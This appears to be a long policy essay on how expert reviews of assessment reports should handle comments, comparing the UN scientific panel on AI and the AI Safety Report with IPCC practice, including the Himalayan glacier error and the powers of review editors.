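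Most of the existing rules protect the panel's members from interference. The United Nations does not review or approve their findings. According to the UN's preliminary report, they have also promised, as UN experts on mission, not to accept instructions from any government. The staff who help with editing and drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance, even though the United Nations University employs them.

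The only provision for outside reviewers is informal consultation. The panel's members choose whom to consult, need not show anyone a full draft, and are not required to read comments from anyone they did not consult. The panel produced its preliminary report through a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 virtual meetings. The report describes itself as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which suggests that most of the consultation was still to come. Nine rapporteurs from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and other UN bodies supported the Secretariat, so those agencies probably had easier access to the discussion than outside researchers did.

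When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, the panel's website had pages for its members, timeline and resources, but none for working methods. A week later, Tucker and colleagues complained that the report does not explain how members decide on content when they disagree. It is unclear whether the panel has published any rules since. According to the report's web page, consultations will continue, and the next annual report will inform the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027. If the panel wants to give outsiders eight weeks with a draft and itself a month to revise, it needs a complete draft by about the beginning of February. Before then, it would have to decide what response it owes to people who comment.

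Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its responses to expert feedback. This would in effect require the panel to respond, but its members would remain independent because they would still make the decisions. Currently, a government or scientist who disputes a finding may have no chance to say so until the panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue, when it is too late to change the text.

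### Should government nominees have a stronger claim than scientists?

The 2024 rulebook gives advisers nominated by governments more rights than advisers the Chair picked for their expertise. The usual argument for such a ranking is that it wins governments' support. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, argue that some indirect political influence makes governments more likely to find a scientific panel's work relevant, and that their support brings it more publicity and more effect on policy. The UK government expects members of the Expert Advisory Panel to share and promote the findings in their own countries. An official whose views were heard during the review is more likely to defend the report at home.

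It is uncertain whether governments need power over a report's text before they will support it, or only need their objections heard. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 AI Safety Report, although neither government could change the findings, which suggests that a hearing may be enough. But a minister risks little by writing a friendly foreword, and a foreword does not commit a government to particular sentences as approving an IPCC summary does. Such a commitment would matter less for AI at present, because the Global Dialogue, where the UN panel presents its findings, has no power to regulate or enforce anything.

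A separate argument concerns legitimacy. Oweke argues that governments give political legitimacy to institutions that respond to their priorities and reflect different national circumstances, and that a panel cut off from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore. Oweke formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to help guide the panel's governance and have a greater role in nominating its experts, while Global North countries opposed any channel for government influence. The bloc had a point, because a government nominee may be the only way for a country with few internationally known AI researchers to get a local problem into the draft. This is a reason to have reviewers from many countries, but it does not show that an official's objection should outrank a scientist's.

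The two groups overlap. The nominees on the UK government's July 2025 list include a computer scientist from the University of São Paulo, for Brazil, and Canada's chief science adviser. The nominees differ from the Senior Advisers mainly in how they got their seats.

The main argument against giving governments a stronger claim is that they will filter the findings. Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval of the summary the IPCC's most serious independence problem. They give no example of a finding that it damaged, but a delegation can weaken a sentence without offering any evidence against it. Oweke, who is more sympathetic to a role for governments, also reports that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Approval would probably be no easier for AI, since some governments want to protect national champions and some use AI in ways that an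 honest report would criticise.

Government approval also takes time. IPCC assessment cycles last six to seven years, according to Oweke, and the long schedule allows extensive review. The UN panel has to report every year, so a government round of eight weeks, followed by a week in plenary, would take about a sixth of the year. The authors would then be defending sentences about AI systems that might already be out of date.

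Keeping governments out does not make an assessment neutral, though. Tucker and colleagues find that the UN panel's report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause much more thinly. They note that these emphases match the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, and the match could reflect a sound judgement of what matters most. But experts, like governments, can filter findings, usually without noticing. Researchers with other agendas are the outsiders most likely to notice, and the panel's present rules do not require anyone to answer their objections.

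### A two-thirds vote on each amendment

Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in April 2025, while UN members were still negotiating the panel's founding resolution. Experts with no direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would then review it. The council could change the text only by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, but any state on it could add a dissenting footnote. Companies and civil society would each have an advisory council that met at least three times a year and commented on the working draft, but these councils could add a footnote only if their members were unanimous.

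The proposal reverses the IPCC plenary's rule that a sentence needs everyone's agreement to stay in the summary. Under the Oxford rule, 27 of the 40 states would have to agree to remove it. A government that disliked the hospital sentence because its own firms sell the tools involved would need 26 allies, which it could hardly win without some argument on the merits. The authors defend their departure from consensus by pointing to the yearly cycle and the breadth of the subject, and they note that the General Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for its most important decisions.

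A two-thirds threshold protects a finding against one government or a handful, but much less when most governments share an interest. Findings about official surveillance, or about ministries that buy AI systems without testing them, might easily offend 27 governments, and those are among the findings citizens most need. The threshold also does not prevent bargaining, in which one state supports a deletion that another wants in return for help with its own.

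The council would also approve the report as a whole, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. If it could withhold approval, 14 states could block the report, or threaten to block it until the experts changed a sentence that only those 14 disliked. Such a threat would get around the protection on single amendments. The proposal makes the experts' text the default for adoption, so the report may be meant to come out even without approval, but the rule would need to make that explicit.

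The General Assembly created a UN panel of experts rather than a council of states. Governments influence it through appointments, since the Secretary-General gave weight to their nominations and the Assembly appointed all 40 members. This gives them much less influence than a vote on the text would, because a government can favour an expert whose views it likes but cannot know three years in advance which finding will trouble it.

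### Ranking objections by their content

All three bodies rank objections mainly by who sends them. For most comments, a better test is whether the sender gives the writers something they can check. A reviewer who cites a third study of attacks on hospitals deserves a written answer whether she is a nominee, a Senior Adviser, a company scientist or a volunteer, because her comment could change what the evidence supports. A nominee who writes only that the sentence is unhelpful gives the writers nothing to check.

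Who sends a comment still matters in a few cases. A government knows when its law on reporting cyberattacks came into force, and a company knows which safeguards it has switched on. Writers should normally accept documented corrections on these points and give a written explanation if they don't. Government nominees could also keep their meetings with the Chair, since a national perspective is often easier to explain in conversation than in writing.

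The Chair of the AI Safety Report and the members of the UN panel could keep the final decision while agreeing to give reasons whenever they reject an objection that comes with evidence. The strongest argument against this is the workload, because a team that publishes every year cannot write thousands of careful replies. Limiting the rule to substantive comments with evidence would cut the number considerably, but it would favour reviewers with the time and library access to look up studies. The Secretariat could partly offset this by letting reviewers identify a claim that has no source and requiring the writers to supply one.

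## Sorting review comments and writing the responses

The IPCC's duty to respond applies to review comments about a missing comma as well as those about a chapter's central finding. At an average of ten minutes a reply, answering the 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment would have taken over 34,000 hours, or about a year's full-time work for twenty people. The roughly 90,000 comments on the Fourth would have taken about 15,000 hours.

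Experts sent 22,205 comments on the first draft of the Fourth Assessment's volume on impacts. On the second draft, experts sent 10,826 and governments 4,047, according to figures the InterAcademy Council compiled. Chapters other than the introduction received between 1,023 comments (small islands) and 2,767 (observed changes in natural and managed systems). Palutikof and colleagues report that for the Fifth Assessment, the volume's second draft alone drew 28,544 comments from 452 experts and 33 governments. That was nearly twice as many as the Fourth Assessment's second draft drew. The first draft of the cities report, a single special report, drew more comments than the first draft of the whole impacts volume did in either assessment.

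The IPCC's own support staff wrote about a quarter of all comments on the four chapters of the Fifth Assessment that Palutikof and colleagues examined closely. They wrote almost half of the 391 comments on the first draft of the Central and South America chapter, and the researchers doubted that the chapter's review would have been adequate without those comments.

### The InterAcademy Council's proposal

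Some people who answered the Council's questionnaire wanted the IPCC to hold fewer reviews, or to separate out trivial comments and undocumented opinions. The Council's committee recommended that authors match the length of a reply to the importance of the comment. Review editors would write a summary of the most significant issues shortly after the comments arrived. The authors would answer those issues in detail, reply briefly to every other non-editorial comment, and not reply to editorial comments.

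For the invented sentence about cyberattacks on hospitals, a review editor would list the problem that both studies count only reported attacks. The authors would have to reply with a paragraph explaining what the third study found and how they had changed the text. A reviewer who asked for a more recent figure would get a one-line reply, and one who preferred "attacks on hospital computers" would get none, though the authors could still use that wording.

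The InterAcademy Council adapted a rule of the US National Research Council, the operating arm of the American national academies. There too, the people who oversee a review summarise its most significant issues, and authors must consider every comment. But authors have to reply in writing only to the significant issues and to other substantive comments that they disagreed with and did not act on. This saves time, but it also encourages token changes, because authors who alter a word or two don't have to explain why they ignored the main point. The InterAcademy Council wanted a short reply to every non-editorial comment, so that readers could trace each revision.

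### What the IPCC adopted and what it declined

The IPCC's leaders responded within a month in *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010). They pointed out that the procedures already required authors to address all comments in writing. They had begun training review editors and had drafted guidance on organising comments by topic and importance. But they warned that a written summary would affect the timing of the review periods and add to the review editors' work. They also regarded classifying the comments as mainly the authors' job.

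Governments also worried about the work involved. In the IPCC's *Compilation of comments received from Governments* (2010), New Zealand supported the recommendation in principle but thought it might be hard to carry out unless the IPCC found ways to reduce the authors' workload. Belgium expected that review editors with a larger role would need more money and perhaps assistants. Finland stressed the growing number of comments and also suggested assistant review editors.

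A note from the IPCC secretariat (2010) gave governments the option of amending the rules in Appendix A or giving the co-chairs more guidance, and they chose guidance. In November 2011 they agreed that a revised note for review editors adequately addressed the Council's recommendations (IPCC, 2011). They also raised the maximum number of review editors per chapter to four because of the workload.

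The IPCC kept the written summary in a weaker form. Under its *Guidance Note of the Role of Review Editors* (2017), for the physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment, review editors were to read every comment on their chapter, then write interim reports on the main concerns, the contentious issues and how to handle them. But they submitted each report after the meeting at which the authors considered the comments, and for the first draft the IPCC did not expect them to advise the authors any earlier. They could raise the issues at the meeting, but their written reports came too late to set the authors' priorities before the work started. In the note, the IPCC also did not ask authors to answer the listed issues at greater length.

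Authors may have given difficult comments more attention. In the IPCC's *Final Report from Review Editors of chapter 1 «Framing and Context»* (2019), the editors certified that the authors had answered all issues, "especially the more important and difficult ones".

The IPCC did not adopt the exemption for editorial comments. In its guide for reviewers of the cities report, the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, still promised an author response to each comment. It asked reviewers not to spend time on editorial points, because copy-editors would correct the final text. Such a request probably helps a little, but even the trained early-career groups wrote many editorial comments.

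The IPCC had reasons to require a response to every comment. In 2011 it was still answering the charge that it ignored its critics, and permission to leave comments unanswered would have looked bad. The rule also avoids arguments about which comments are editorial. The rule could still change, since governments took up a review of the IPCC's principles and procedures in 2026. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, suggestions for targeted changes gave way to calls for a comprehensive review with no deadline.

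### The hours for one chapter

The Asia chapter of the Fourth Assessment, which gave the wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers, shows how much time the Council's proposal might have saved. The chapter's first draft received 882 comments from experts, and its second received 526 from experts and 145 from governments, for a total of 1,553. At an assumed ten minutes each, the replies would have taken about 259 hours.

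The table estimates the hours under the Council's proposal. The total number of comments is real, but the times and the split between the three types are assumptions.

| Type of comment | Number | Time per reply | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major issues | 30 | 2 hours | 60 |
| Other substantive comments | 900 | 3 minutes | 45 |
| Editorial comments | 623 | No reply | 0 |
| Total | 1,553 | | 105 |

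The assumed editorial share of 40 per cent falls between two measured shares. Palutikof and colleagues classed 30 per cent of the comments on four chapters as minor or stylistic, and the organisers of the early-career groups classed about half of their groups' comments as editorial.

On these assumptions, the proposal cuts the authors' hours by about 60 per cent, and they spend more than half of the remaining time on the 30 issues most likely to change the chapter. Sorting the comments, at a minute each, would take someone another 26 hours and bring the total to 131.

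The saving also depends heavily on the assumption that authors now spend ten minutes on each comment. The proposal averages about four minutes per comment, so authors who already reply that quickly would save nothing. This may be why New Zealand expected the recommendation to increase work, although it was meant to reduce it. Even then, authors would use their time better, because they would no longer spend as long on a missing comma as on an objection that could overturn a finding.

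By the same arithmetic, the AI Safety Report's writers would probably have time to reply to its reviewers. The 2026 edition names about 175, counting each company and civil society organisation as one. If each sent 24 comments, the average in the early-career groups, there would be 4,200. Replies at ten minutes each would take 700 hours, or about 21 for each of the 33 writers. With the split and times assumed for the Asia chapter, they would take about 284 hours, or less than nine per writer. A large company could easily send more than 24 comments, but even if the total were three times as high, the Asia chapter's assumptions would give about 26 hours per writer, which is manageable for a yearly report.

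### Sorting the comments

If editorial comments get no reply, labelling a comment "editorial" can amount to rejecting it without giving a reason. Suppose a reviewer asks the writers to change "AI agents can find security flaws" to "AI agents have found security flaws". The change replaces a general claim about ability with a report of something that has happened, even though it looks like a point of grammar. Palutikof and colleagues classed a similar request, to write that climate change "may" rather than "will" have some effect, as a comment that could improve a chapter's substance, not as a matter of style.

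Their study also shows why there should be few categories. Two people first sorted the comments into ten categories and disagreed too often for the results to be usable. After the researchers merged the ten into five, agreement was satisfactory. An AI report needs only two labels, editorial and substantive, and a separate list of major issues. Sorters should treat doubtful cases as substantive, since an unnecessary reply takes only a few minutes. Reviewers could label their own comments when they submit them. If the Secretariat changes a label, it could tell the reviewer and allow a few days for objections.

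Compiling the list of major issues takes more judgment. The IPCC's 2017 guidance directs review editors to comments that contradict one another, would require considerable rewriting or involve a scientific controversy. The InterAcademy Council wanted them to pay special attention to comments that point out contradictions in the draft, missing literature or possible errors. An AI report's list should also include any substantive objection to a claim in its executive summary.

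The number of comments on a passage is a poor guide to its importance. Geo-engineering was a minor topic in one chapter of the Fifth Assessment, but its page and a half in the first draft drew 53 comments, while the chapter averaged 10 per page. In an AI report, a paragraph on human extinction might attract dozens of comments from people who disagree about it in principle, but two swapped columns in a table on job losses belong on the list too, even if only one reviewer notices them.

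The sorter should also split up comments that make several points. Many of the staff comments on the Fourth Assessment shared a single cell of the spreadsheet, which prevented Palutikof and colleagues from repeating part of their analysis. When five objections arrive in one paragraph, authors can also answer the easiest one and appear to have answered them all.

### The response table

A response table is a list that sets each review comment beside the authors' written reply. The Himalayan extract that the InterAcademy Council printed had three columns: a comment number, the comment and the writing team's notes. With a single column for notes, authors can easily record a decision without a reason, or a reason without the change that followed. A better table would have separate fields for:

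- the comment's number, and the page and line of the draft it refers to;
- the reviewer's name and employer or nominating government, which the Secretariat can hide while the writers draft their replies;
- the comment in the reviewer's own words, with any source cited;
- its label (major, other substantive or editorial);
- the decision (accepted, partly accepted or rejected) and the reason for it;
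- the new wording and its place in the revised draft;
- the names of the writer who drafted the reply and a colleague who checked it.

Recording the writer's name in the table matters because some writers have ties to the people whose comments they answer. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue that shared nationality between authors and governments can bias a report, and they test this on government comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's latest volume on cutting emissions. In AI, the tie could equally be a former employer. If the table names both the writer and the commenter, the Secretariat can spot a tie and give the comment to a different writer.

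Suppose a draft contains the sentence "AI agents can complete most programming tasks that take a professional a full day" and cites one benchmark, a standard set of test problems. The table gives examples of good replies to three invented comments on this sentence.

| Comment | Decision | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark includes automated tests that show the agent whether its code works. Programmers often have no such tests. | Accepted | The sentence now ends "when automated tests show whether the code works". We made the same change in the executive summary. |
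| This is out of date. Our company's new model completes 81 per cent of the tasks, so "most" should be "nearly all". | Partly accepted | We added the 81 per cent and stated that the company ran the test itself. We kept "most" because the model still failed on about one task in five. |
| Delete the sentence. In a recent trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. | Rejected | The trial measured people working with an AI assistant, while this sentence concerns agents working alone. We discuss the trial in the section on productivity. |

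All three replies are short, but a reader could check each against the revised draft or the source. Partial acceptance is probably the hardest to explain, because writers have to identify the part of the comment they did not accept. If they wrote only "Accepted, figure added", the company would reasonably expect to see "nearly all" in the next draft.

The reviewer who cited the trial may still be right, because people usually have to check an agent's work, and the time this takes might make the trial relevant. Because the writers gave their reason, the reviewer can answer it in the next round instead of repeating the original comment.

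### Signs that the replies are failing

Some bad replies are easy to find, even for someone who knows little about the subject. The Secretariat can look for:

- **Replies that promise later action.** "We will consider this in the final version", which is roughly what a reviewer of the glacier passage was told, commits nobody to anything. A row should stay open until it gives the new wording and its location, or a reason for leaving the text alone.
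- **Rejections without a reason.** "Disagree" tells the reviewer nothing. "No space" is sometimes true, since drafts have page limits, but the writers should add why the point matters less than what they kept.
- **Identical replies to different points.** If the Secretariat sorts the replies alphabetically, repeated ones appear together. "See the reply to comment 212" is fine, as long as that reply deals with the point.
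- **Acceptances that changed nothing.** Software that compares the two drafts will show whether the passage is different.

A few of these in a thousand rows probably mean that a writer was tired. If they cluster in one section, its writers may have run out of time, and the Secretariat can find them help. If they cluster in one reviewer's comments, the writers may have stopped taking that person seriously, and somebody else should reread the comments.

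It is not known how common such replies are at the IPCC. Palutikof and colleagues analysed the comments but not the IPCC authors' responses, which they said deserved a separate paper. A team without such figures could check 50 random replies and every rejection of a major issue. The check would take a day or two and should happen while the writers can still correct the text.

### Handling organised campaigns

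An open review can attract people who want to overwhelm it. Some of the InterAcademy Council's respondents feared organised campaigns by people with strong views on climate change, and suggested requiring reviewers to support their opinions with evidence or citations. AI is at least as divisive, and a union or an accelerationist group, one that wants AI developed as fast as possible, could easily persuade a few hundred supporters to comment.

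Coordination alone is no reason to discount a comment. The early-career groups coordinated their reviews too, and *Engagement of early career researchers in collaborative assessments of IPCC reports* found that the first group's members wrote about 32 comments each, compared with 26 for the other expert reviewers of the same draft. A campaign causes trouble when it sends hundreds of copies of one point, because the report's authors must then answer each copy or start ignoring comments.

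The simplest way to handle a mass comment campaign is to answer each distinct point once. Suppose 300 people write that a draft exaggerates the threat of AI to office jobs. The Secretariat can enter the point in one row of the comment table, attach the names of all 300 senders and send them all the same reply. Writing separate replies at three minutes each would take 15 hours. Every sender gets an answer, but the number of senders gives the objection no extra weight.

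Someone must read every copy before merging them, because one of the 300 may cite a study that the others don't, and that comment would need its own row. The Secretariat should also group comments by the point they make, not their wording, since a campaign can now use a language model to phrase one objection in hundreds of ways.

Requiring reviewers to cite evidence would reduce the number of comments, but it would also exclude anyone objecting that a claim in the report lacks evidence. The Indian government cited no study when it called the IPCC's claim about Himalayan glaciers drastic and rightly asked for a reference. It would be better to base the length of each reply on the evidence in the comment, so that an unsupported opinion gets one line citing the sources for the disputed sentence.

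A limit on the number of comments per person would have a similar drawback, because it would restrict the rare expert who reads the whole draft carefully. The Secretariat could instead ask anyone who sends more than 100 comments to mark the ten most important. The writers would start with those ten and still reply to the other substantive comments.

The AI Safety Report invites its reviewers, so a mass comment campaign is unlikely. A more realistic problem is that several companies might submit the same text, drafted by their trade association, and appear to have reached the same view independently. The Secretariat could ask reviewers on the submission form whether anyone else helped write their comments. If four companies sent the same text, the Secretariat would enter it once and list all four companies and the association.

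Some reviewers will resubmit an objection that the writers have already rejected. If the reviewer adds nothing new, the writers need only refer to their earlier reply. If the reviewer adds a study or shows that the reason for the rejection was wrong, the writers should treat the objection as a new comment.

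## What IPCC review editors could and could not do

The IPCC relies on review editors to notice when authors have ignored a comment or answered it badly. Annex 1 of Appendix A describes their task in the same words in the IPCC's 2013 version as in the version the InterAcademy Council examined in 2010. Review editors help Working Group leaders find expert reviewers, and they advise authors on contentious issues. They must also "ensure" that all substantive comments from experts and governments get appropriate consideration and that the text adequately reflects genuine controversies.

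Review editors attend the meetings at which authors go through the results of each review round, and they submit a written report to the session at which governments accept the volume. They may not write or review the chapter they edit. According to the annex, their work is particularly heavy in the final stages, when the authors are also busiest.

### A duty without a matching power

Despite the strong verb "ensure", the same annex leaves responsibility for the final text with the lead authors and doesn't let a review editor change a sentence, hold back a chapter or refuse a reply. Suppose the invented sentence about cyberattacks on hospitals had appeared in an IPCC chapter, and the authors had answered the reviewer who found the third study with only "Noted". A review editor could raise this at the authors' meeting, explain why the third study matters and suggest a better sentence.

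If the authors still refused, the editor could ask for an annex to the report describing the disagreement, and could mention the refusal in the written report to governments. By then the chapter would be finished, and because delegates accept it only as part of a whole volume, they would be unlikely to act on one sentence. In practice, an editor's influence came mainly from the authors' wish to avoid an awkward conversation or report.

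Review editors also depended on the people whose work they checked. The Working Group Bureau, a small elected group of scientists led by the co-chairs, chooses both the authors and the review editors. The co-chairs are also responsible for preparing the volume. Each chapter should normally have a Bureau member as one of its review editors. This helps because authors are more likely to listen to someone who helped appoint them than to a professor they have never met. But Bureau members also have an interest in publishing the volume on time, which could discourage them from objecting when they think a chapter has dismissed its critics.

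The IPCC's rules assigned review editors to every chapter and to the technical summary, but not to the important Summary for Policymakers, which is shorter and less detailed than the technical summary.

### The comments on the Himalayan glaciers

The Asia chapter of the Fourth Assessment's volume on impacts put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. That contradicts the next sentence, which gave their likely total area that year as 100,000 square kilometres, down from 500,000. The chapter's source was a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation organisation, not a journal article.

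The InterAcademy Council could reconstruct the review because the IPCC had kept the comments on the chapter and the writing team's notes. Six experts read the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. Experts made 12 comments on the second draft. The table shows the four of these that the Council's committee printed, and one government comment on the draft summary.

| Comment | Reviewer | Objection | Writing team's note |
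|---|---|---|---|
| E10-466 | David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | The text gives an area of 100,000 after stating that the glaciers will disappear. | "Missed to clarify this one" |
| E10-468 | Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | The claim may not hold for the very large Karakoram glaciers in the western Himalaya. She cited four papers. | The team could not get hold of the papers and would consider them in the final version. |
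| E10-471 and E10-472 | Clair Hanson, IPCC support staff | The last six pages have only three references, and this section has only one. | "More references added" |
| GSPM-643 | Government of India, on the draft summary | The conclusion is "very drastic" and needs a reference, or the authors should delete it. | The team removed boxes, then reworded and shortened the statements. |

Saltz's comment was the strongest of the five, although it was only seven words long. Anyone could check it without knowing about glaciers, and the authors conceded that they had overlooked it. The Council's committee wrote that the authors did not change the text, but the draft and published versions it printed differ by a few words. The total area "will shrink" in the draft and "will likely shrink" in the published chapter. Someone seems to have edited the sentence that Saltz had questioned and left the contradiction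 in place.

Fowler's comment required the authors to do some reading. The committee looked at two of the four papers she cited. Hewitt's paper reported widespread evidence that glaciers in the central Karakoram had expanded in the late 1990s, after decades of decline. Fowler and Archer's paper connected the thickening and expansion of Karakoram glaciers with falling summer temperatures and runoff, and contrasted this growth with widespread retreat in the eastern Himalayas.

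These papers showed that a sweeping statement about Himalayan glaciers was unreliable, but they did not disprove the 2035 date, since they concerned one part of the region and the second described rapid decay elsewhere. The committee said only that the articles were "more cautious" about the disappearance of the glaciers.

The authors' reason for not reading the four papers was weak. Fowler had co-written two of them, and her name and university appeared beside her comment, so the authors could probably have got copies by e-mailing her. Appendix A requires co-chairs to give reviewers, on request, hard-to-find material that a draft cites, but there is no matching rule to help authors find papers that reviewers cite.

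Hanson's comments pointed to the underlying problem, that the section had almost no sources, though they did not mention glaciers. The authors replied that they had added references, but the published passage on 2035 that the committee quoted still cited only WWF.

The Indian government made much the same point. Its comment concerned the Summary for Policymakers, so no review editor was responsible for it. The writing team's note describes how they shortened the summary, which may have removed India's immediate complaint, but the note gives no reference. The printed record contains no sign that anyone passed the request on to the Asia chapter's writing team, who would then have had to look again at the WWF report. An assessment could prevent this by sending every comment on the summary to whoever oversees the chapter behind it.

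### Who failed

According to the InterAcademy Council, the authors did not consider Saltz's and Fowler's comments carefully, and the review editors did not ensure that the authors had dealt with the comments or that the chapter reflected the controversy Fowler had raised. The editors' failure matters more for the design of a review, because authors who are short of time will always miss some comments, and the IPCC had appointed review editors to catch them.

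There is less evidence about the editors, though. The committee worked from the draft text, the comments and the writing team's notes, and the notes it printed contain nothing from the review editors. The editors may never have looked at these replies, or they may have objected to them without success. The finding is fair in either case, since the editors had to "ensure" a result, but the remedy would differ. They needed more time or help if they missed the replies, and more power if the authors ignored their objections.

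Lack of time is a plausible explanation. Saltz's and Fowler's comments were among the 671 on the chapter's second draft. If an editor spent three minutes reading each comment with its reply and the revised passage, the check would take about 34 hours. Opening the cited studies as well would take longer. The editors also had jobs elsewhere.

The committee blamed only the lead authors for relying on the WWF report without evaluating it properly. This was generous to the review editors, because the rules of the time also required them to ensure that authors selected and used unpublished and non-peer-reviewed sources consistently across the report.

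The case can't show how often review editors failed, because the committee picked it for being notorious. It is better evidence of how a bad reply could get through. In two of the notes in the table, the authors admitted they had not yet dealt with the point, and the passage was published anyway.

### Did the recommendation fit the diagnosis?

Nearly everyone the InterAcademy Council heard from on the subject thought review editors needed more authority to make authors consider comments carefully and document their responses. The council's committee found that authors on a tight schedule did not always revise the text adequately, and that review editors did not always demand an explanation when authors rejected a comment. It thought review editors would benefit from clearer guidance and staff support, perhaps from the Technical Support Units that serve each Working Group.

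The committee recommended that the IPCC "encourage Review Editors to fully exercise their authority", which was more modest than what people had asked for. It apparently believed that editors had enough authority but were not using it, while its witnesses thought they had too little. The committee did not list the powers that editors were neglecting, and Appendix A gives them few.

In the glacier case, encouragement might have been enough. The authors had admitted missing Saltz's point and promised to consider Fowler's papers, so they would probably not have resisted an editor's reminder. The power to block the text would not have helped an editor who had not read the notes.

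Unexplained rejections are a harder problem, because the authors may not want to explain themselves. They may think the critic is wrong, a rival or a nuisance. An editor in 2010 could ask for a reason, and an editor with the IPCC's encouragement could ask more firmly, but the authors could refuse either one.

The committee could have recommended letting editors send back any reply that gave no reason, while authors kept control of the text. Authors already had to respond in writing, so this would only have let editors enforce an existing duty. It would have taken some time in a crowded schedule, but writing a missing reason usually takes a few minutes.

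Giving review editors the power to block sentences would have been riskier. The IPCC chooses them partly from lists that governments supply, so a government could have used an editor it had nominated to hold up a chapter. Editors who could only demand a reason would be much less useful for this, because the authors could give the reason and carry on.

The IPCC already has a stricter check for changes that governments request. When delegates go through the longer text of the Synthesis Report, they note where it has to change. IPCC Bureau members who are not authors then act as review editors and make sure the revised text follows the delegates' directions. The revised sections go back to the delegates, who can ask for further changes if they still find inconsistencies. An expert who comments on the second draft of a chapter has no such chance to check the authors' revision.

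The committee accepted that its proposals would not make the review truly independent as long as the co-chairs both prepared the report and selected the review editors. But it was unsure whether any scientific body had the legitimacy and capacity to run an independent review of this size, so it discussed some options without recommending any.

The committee made no formal recommendation about the editors' independence, which probably made the problem easier to overlook. In their reply, the IPCC's leaders addressed some other points that the committee had raised without a recommendation, such as letting scientists adjust a report's outline after governments have approved it. They did not mention who selects the editors in their answer on review. A secretariat note setting out the options for governments also left this out, quoting the formal recommendations on review but not the committee's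 remark about independence (IPCC, 2010).

### What the IPCC changed

In their reply, the IPCC's leaders described a stronger role for review editors than Appendix A did. They wrote that editors had "the authority and the responsibility to insist on the highest standards", and that training would ensure both editors and authors understood this. For the Fifth Assessment, all three Working Groups selected review editors at the same time as authors, which they had not done before. Many of the editors were among the most senior scientists in their fields. Senior scientists are harder for authors to ignore, but they also tend to have less time to read comments.

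The Working Group on cutting emissions took the most practical steps. After the second draft of its special report on renewable energy, it held a telephone conference with each chapter's review editors and asked about the chapter's quality, its progress since the first draft, and whether the authors had handled comments and non-journal sources well. It also gave them a file on the report's non-journal sources, which recorded why the authors had cited each one, who had commissioned it and what kind of review it had received. A file like this for the Asia chapter would have listed the WWF report for its review editors.

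Governments adopted general guidance on the role at their October 2010 session. In May 2011 they asked the Working Groups for a further note that "fully responds" to the Council's recommendations, and they kept open the option of changing the rules later. They approved the new note six months later. According to the IPCC's decisions from that session, they also invited the co-chairs to monitor in their own progress reports how the note was being applied. The co-chairs would therefore report on whether the system worked, although they had selected the editors and the editors were checking their volumes.

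At the same session, governments set a limit of four review editors per chapter. This probably added few editors, because the task group that proposed the limit wanted the rules to match existing practice. Governments amended Appendix A again in 2012 and 2013 but did not change its description of the editors' function.

The table sets the problems that the Council's committee described beside its proposals and the later rules.

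| Problem in 2010 | Committee's proposal | Later rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Authors had too little time to revise | Recommended brief replies to minor comments and none to editorial ones | Authors still reply to every comment |
| Editors accepted rejections without an explanation | Recommended that the IPCC encourage editors to use their authority | Guidance and training, with the same mandate |
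| Editors needed staff support | Suggested help from the Technical Support Units, without a formal recommendation | Up to four editors per chapter, and staff who compile the comments |
| Co-chairs chose the editors | Discussed independent selection, without a formal recommendation | The Working Group Bureau still selects them, but reports to governments on the process |
| Authors did not follow the rules on non-journal sources | Recommended stricter enforcement and suggested that editors could do it | Coordinating lead authors ensure compliance, and editors give support and guidance |

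The IPCC's rules on sources moved away from what the committee had suggested. In 2010, review editors had to "ensure" that non-journal sources were used consistently. The 2013 text transferred this duty to the coordinating lead authors, who write the chapter and must ensure that it follows the procedure, while review editors "support and provide guidance". The new procedure is better in other ways, because it covers all literature and rules out blogs and broadcast media.

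### Would review editors catch the glacier error now?

The IPCC's guidance for the physical science volume of the Sixth Assessment is the clearest account of what the IPCC later expected from review editors. The guidance did not cover the volume on impacts, which contains the regional chapters, but it can still be tested against the glacier comments.

An editor might have become suspicious as early as the first draft. In their first interim report, editors were to list sections that appeared to have had too little review and suggest specific people to read them in the next round. Six experts had read the glacier section without criticizing it, so a careful editor might have asked for a specialist on Himalayan ice. This addition to the role is useful and requires no power over the authors. In this case, though, the second draft reached a well-qualified reviewer anyway, and the authors failed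 to act on what she told them.

Fowler's comment would probably have received more attention under this guidance, which told editors to focus on scientific controversies. A comment that cites four papers against a claim is easy to recognise as part of one. If the authors could not find the papers, the Technical Support Unit could have asked her for copies, since all direct follow-up with reviewers had to go through it.

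An editor might still have missed Saltz's comment. The other comments the guidance singled out were those that contradicted one another or called for considerable rewriting. His did neither, since it pointed out a contradiction within the draft that the authors could have fixed by correcting one sentence. The Council's committee had wanted editors to pay special attention to contradictions in the text, but the guidance did not list them. Editors were supposed to read every comment, so a diligent one would have seen his, but an editor with hundreds of them is likely to start with the listed categories.

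The timing of the reports was also a weakness. Editors gave written feedback on the authors' replies to first-draft comments in their second interim report, after the meeting at which the authors considered comments on the second draft. Both of the crucial glacier comments were on the second draft, and neither interim report covered the replies to that draft's comments. Editors could raise these replies at the meeting or informally afterwards, but the only written report left was the final one, which they submitted shortly before governments met to approve the volume.

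A third interim report could close this gap. It would need only a page to list the replies to comments on the second draft that still gave no reason or promised a change the authors had not made. The editors would have to send it while the authors could still revise the chapter, perhaps two weeks before they finished the final draft.

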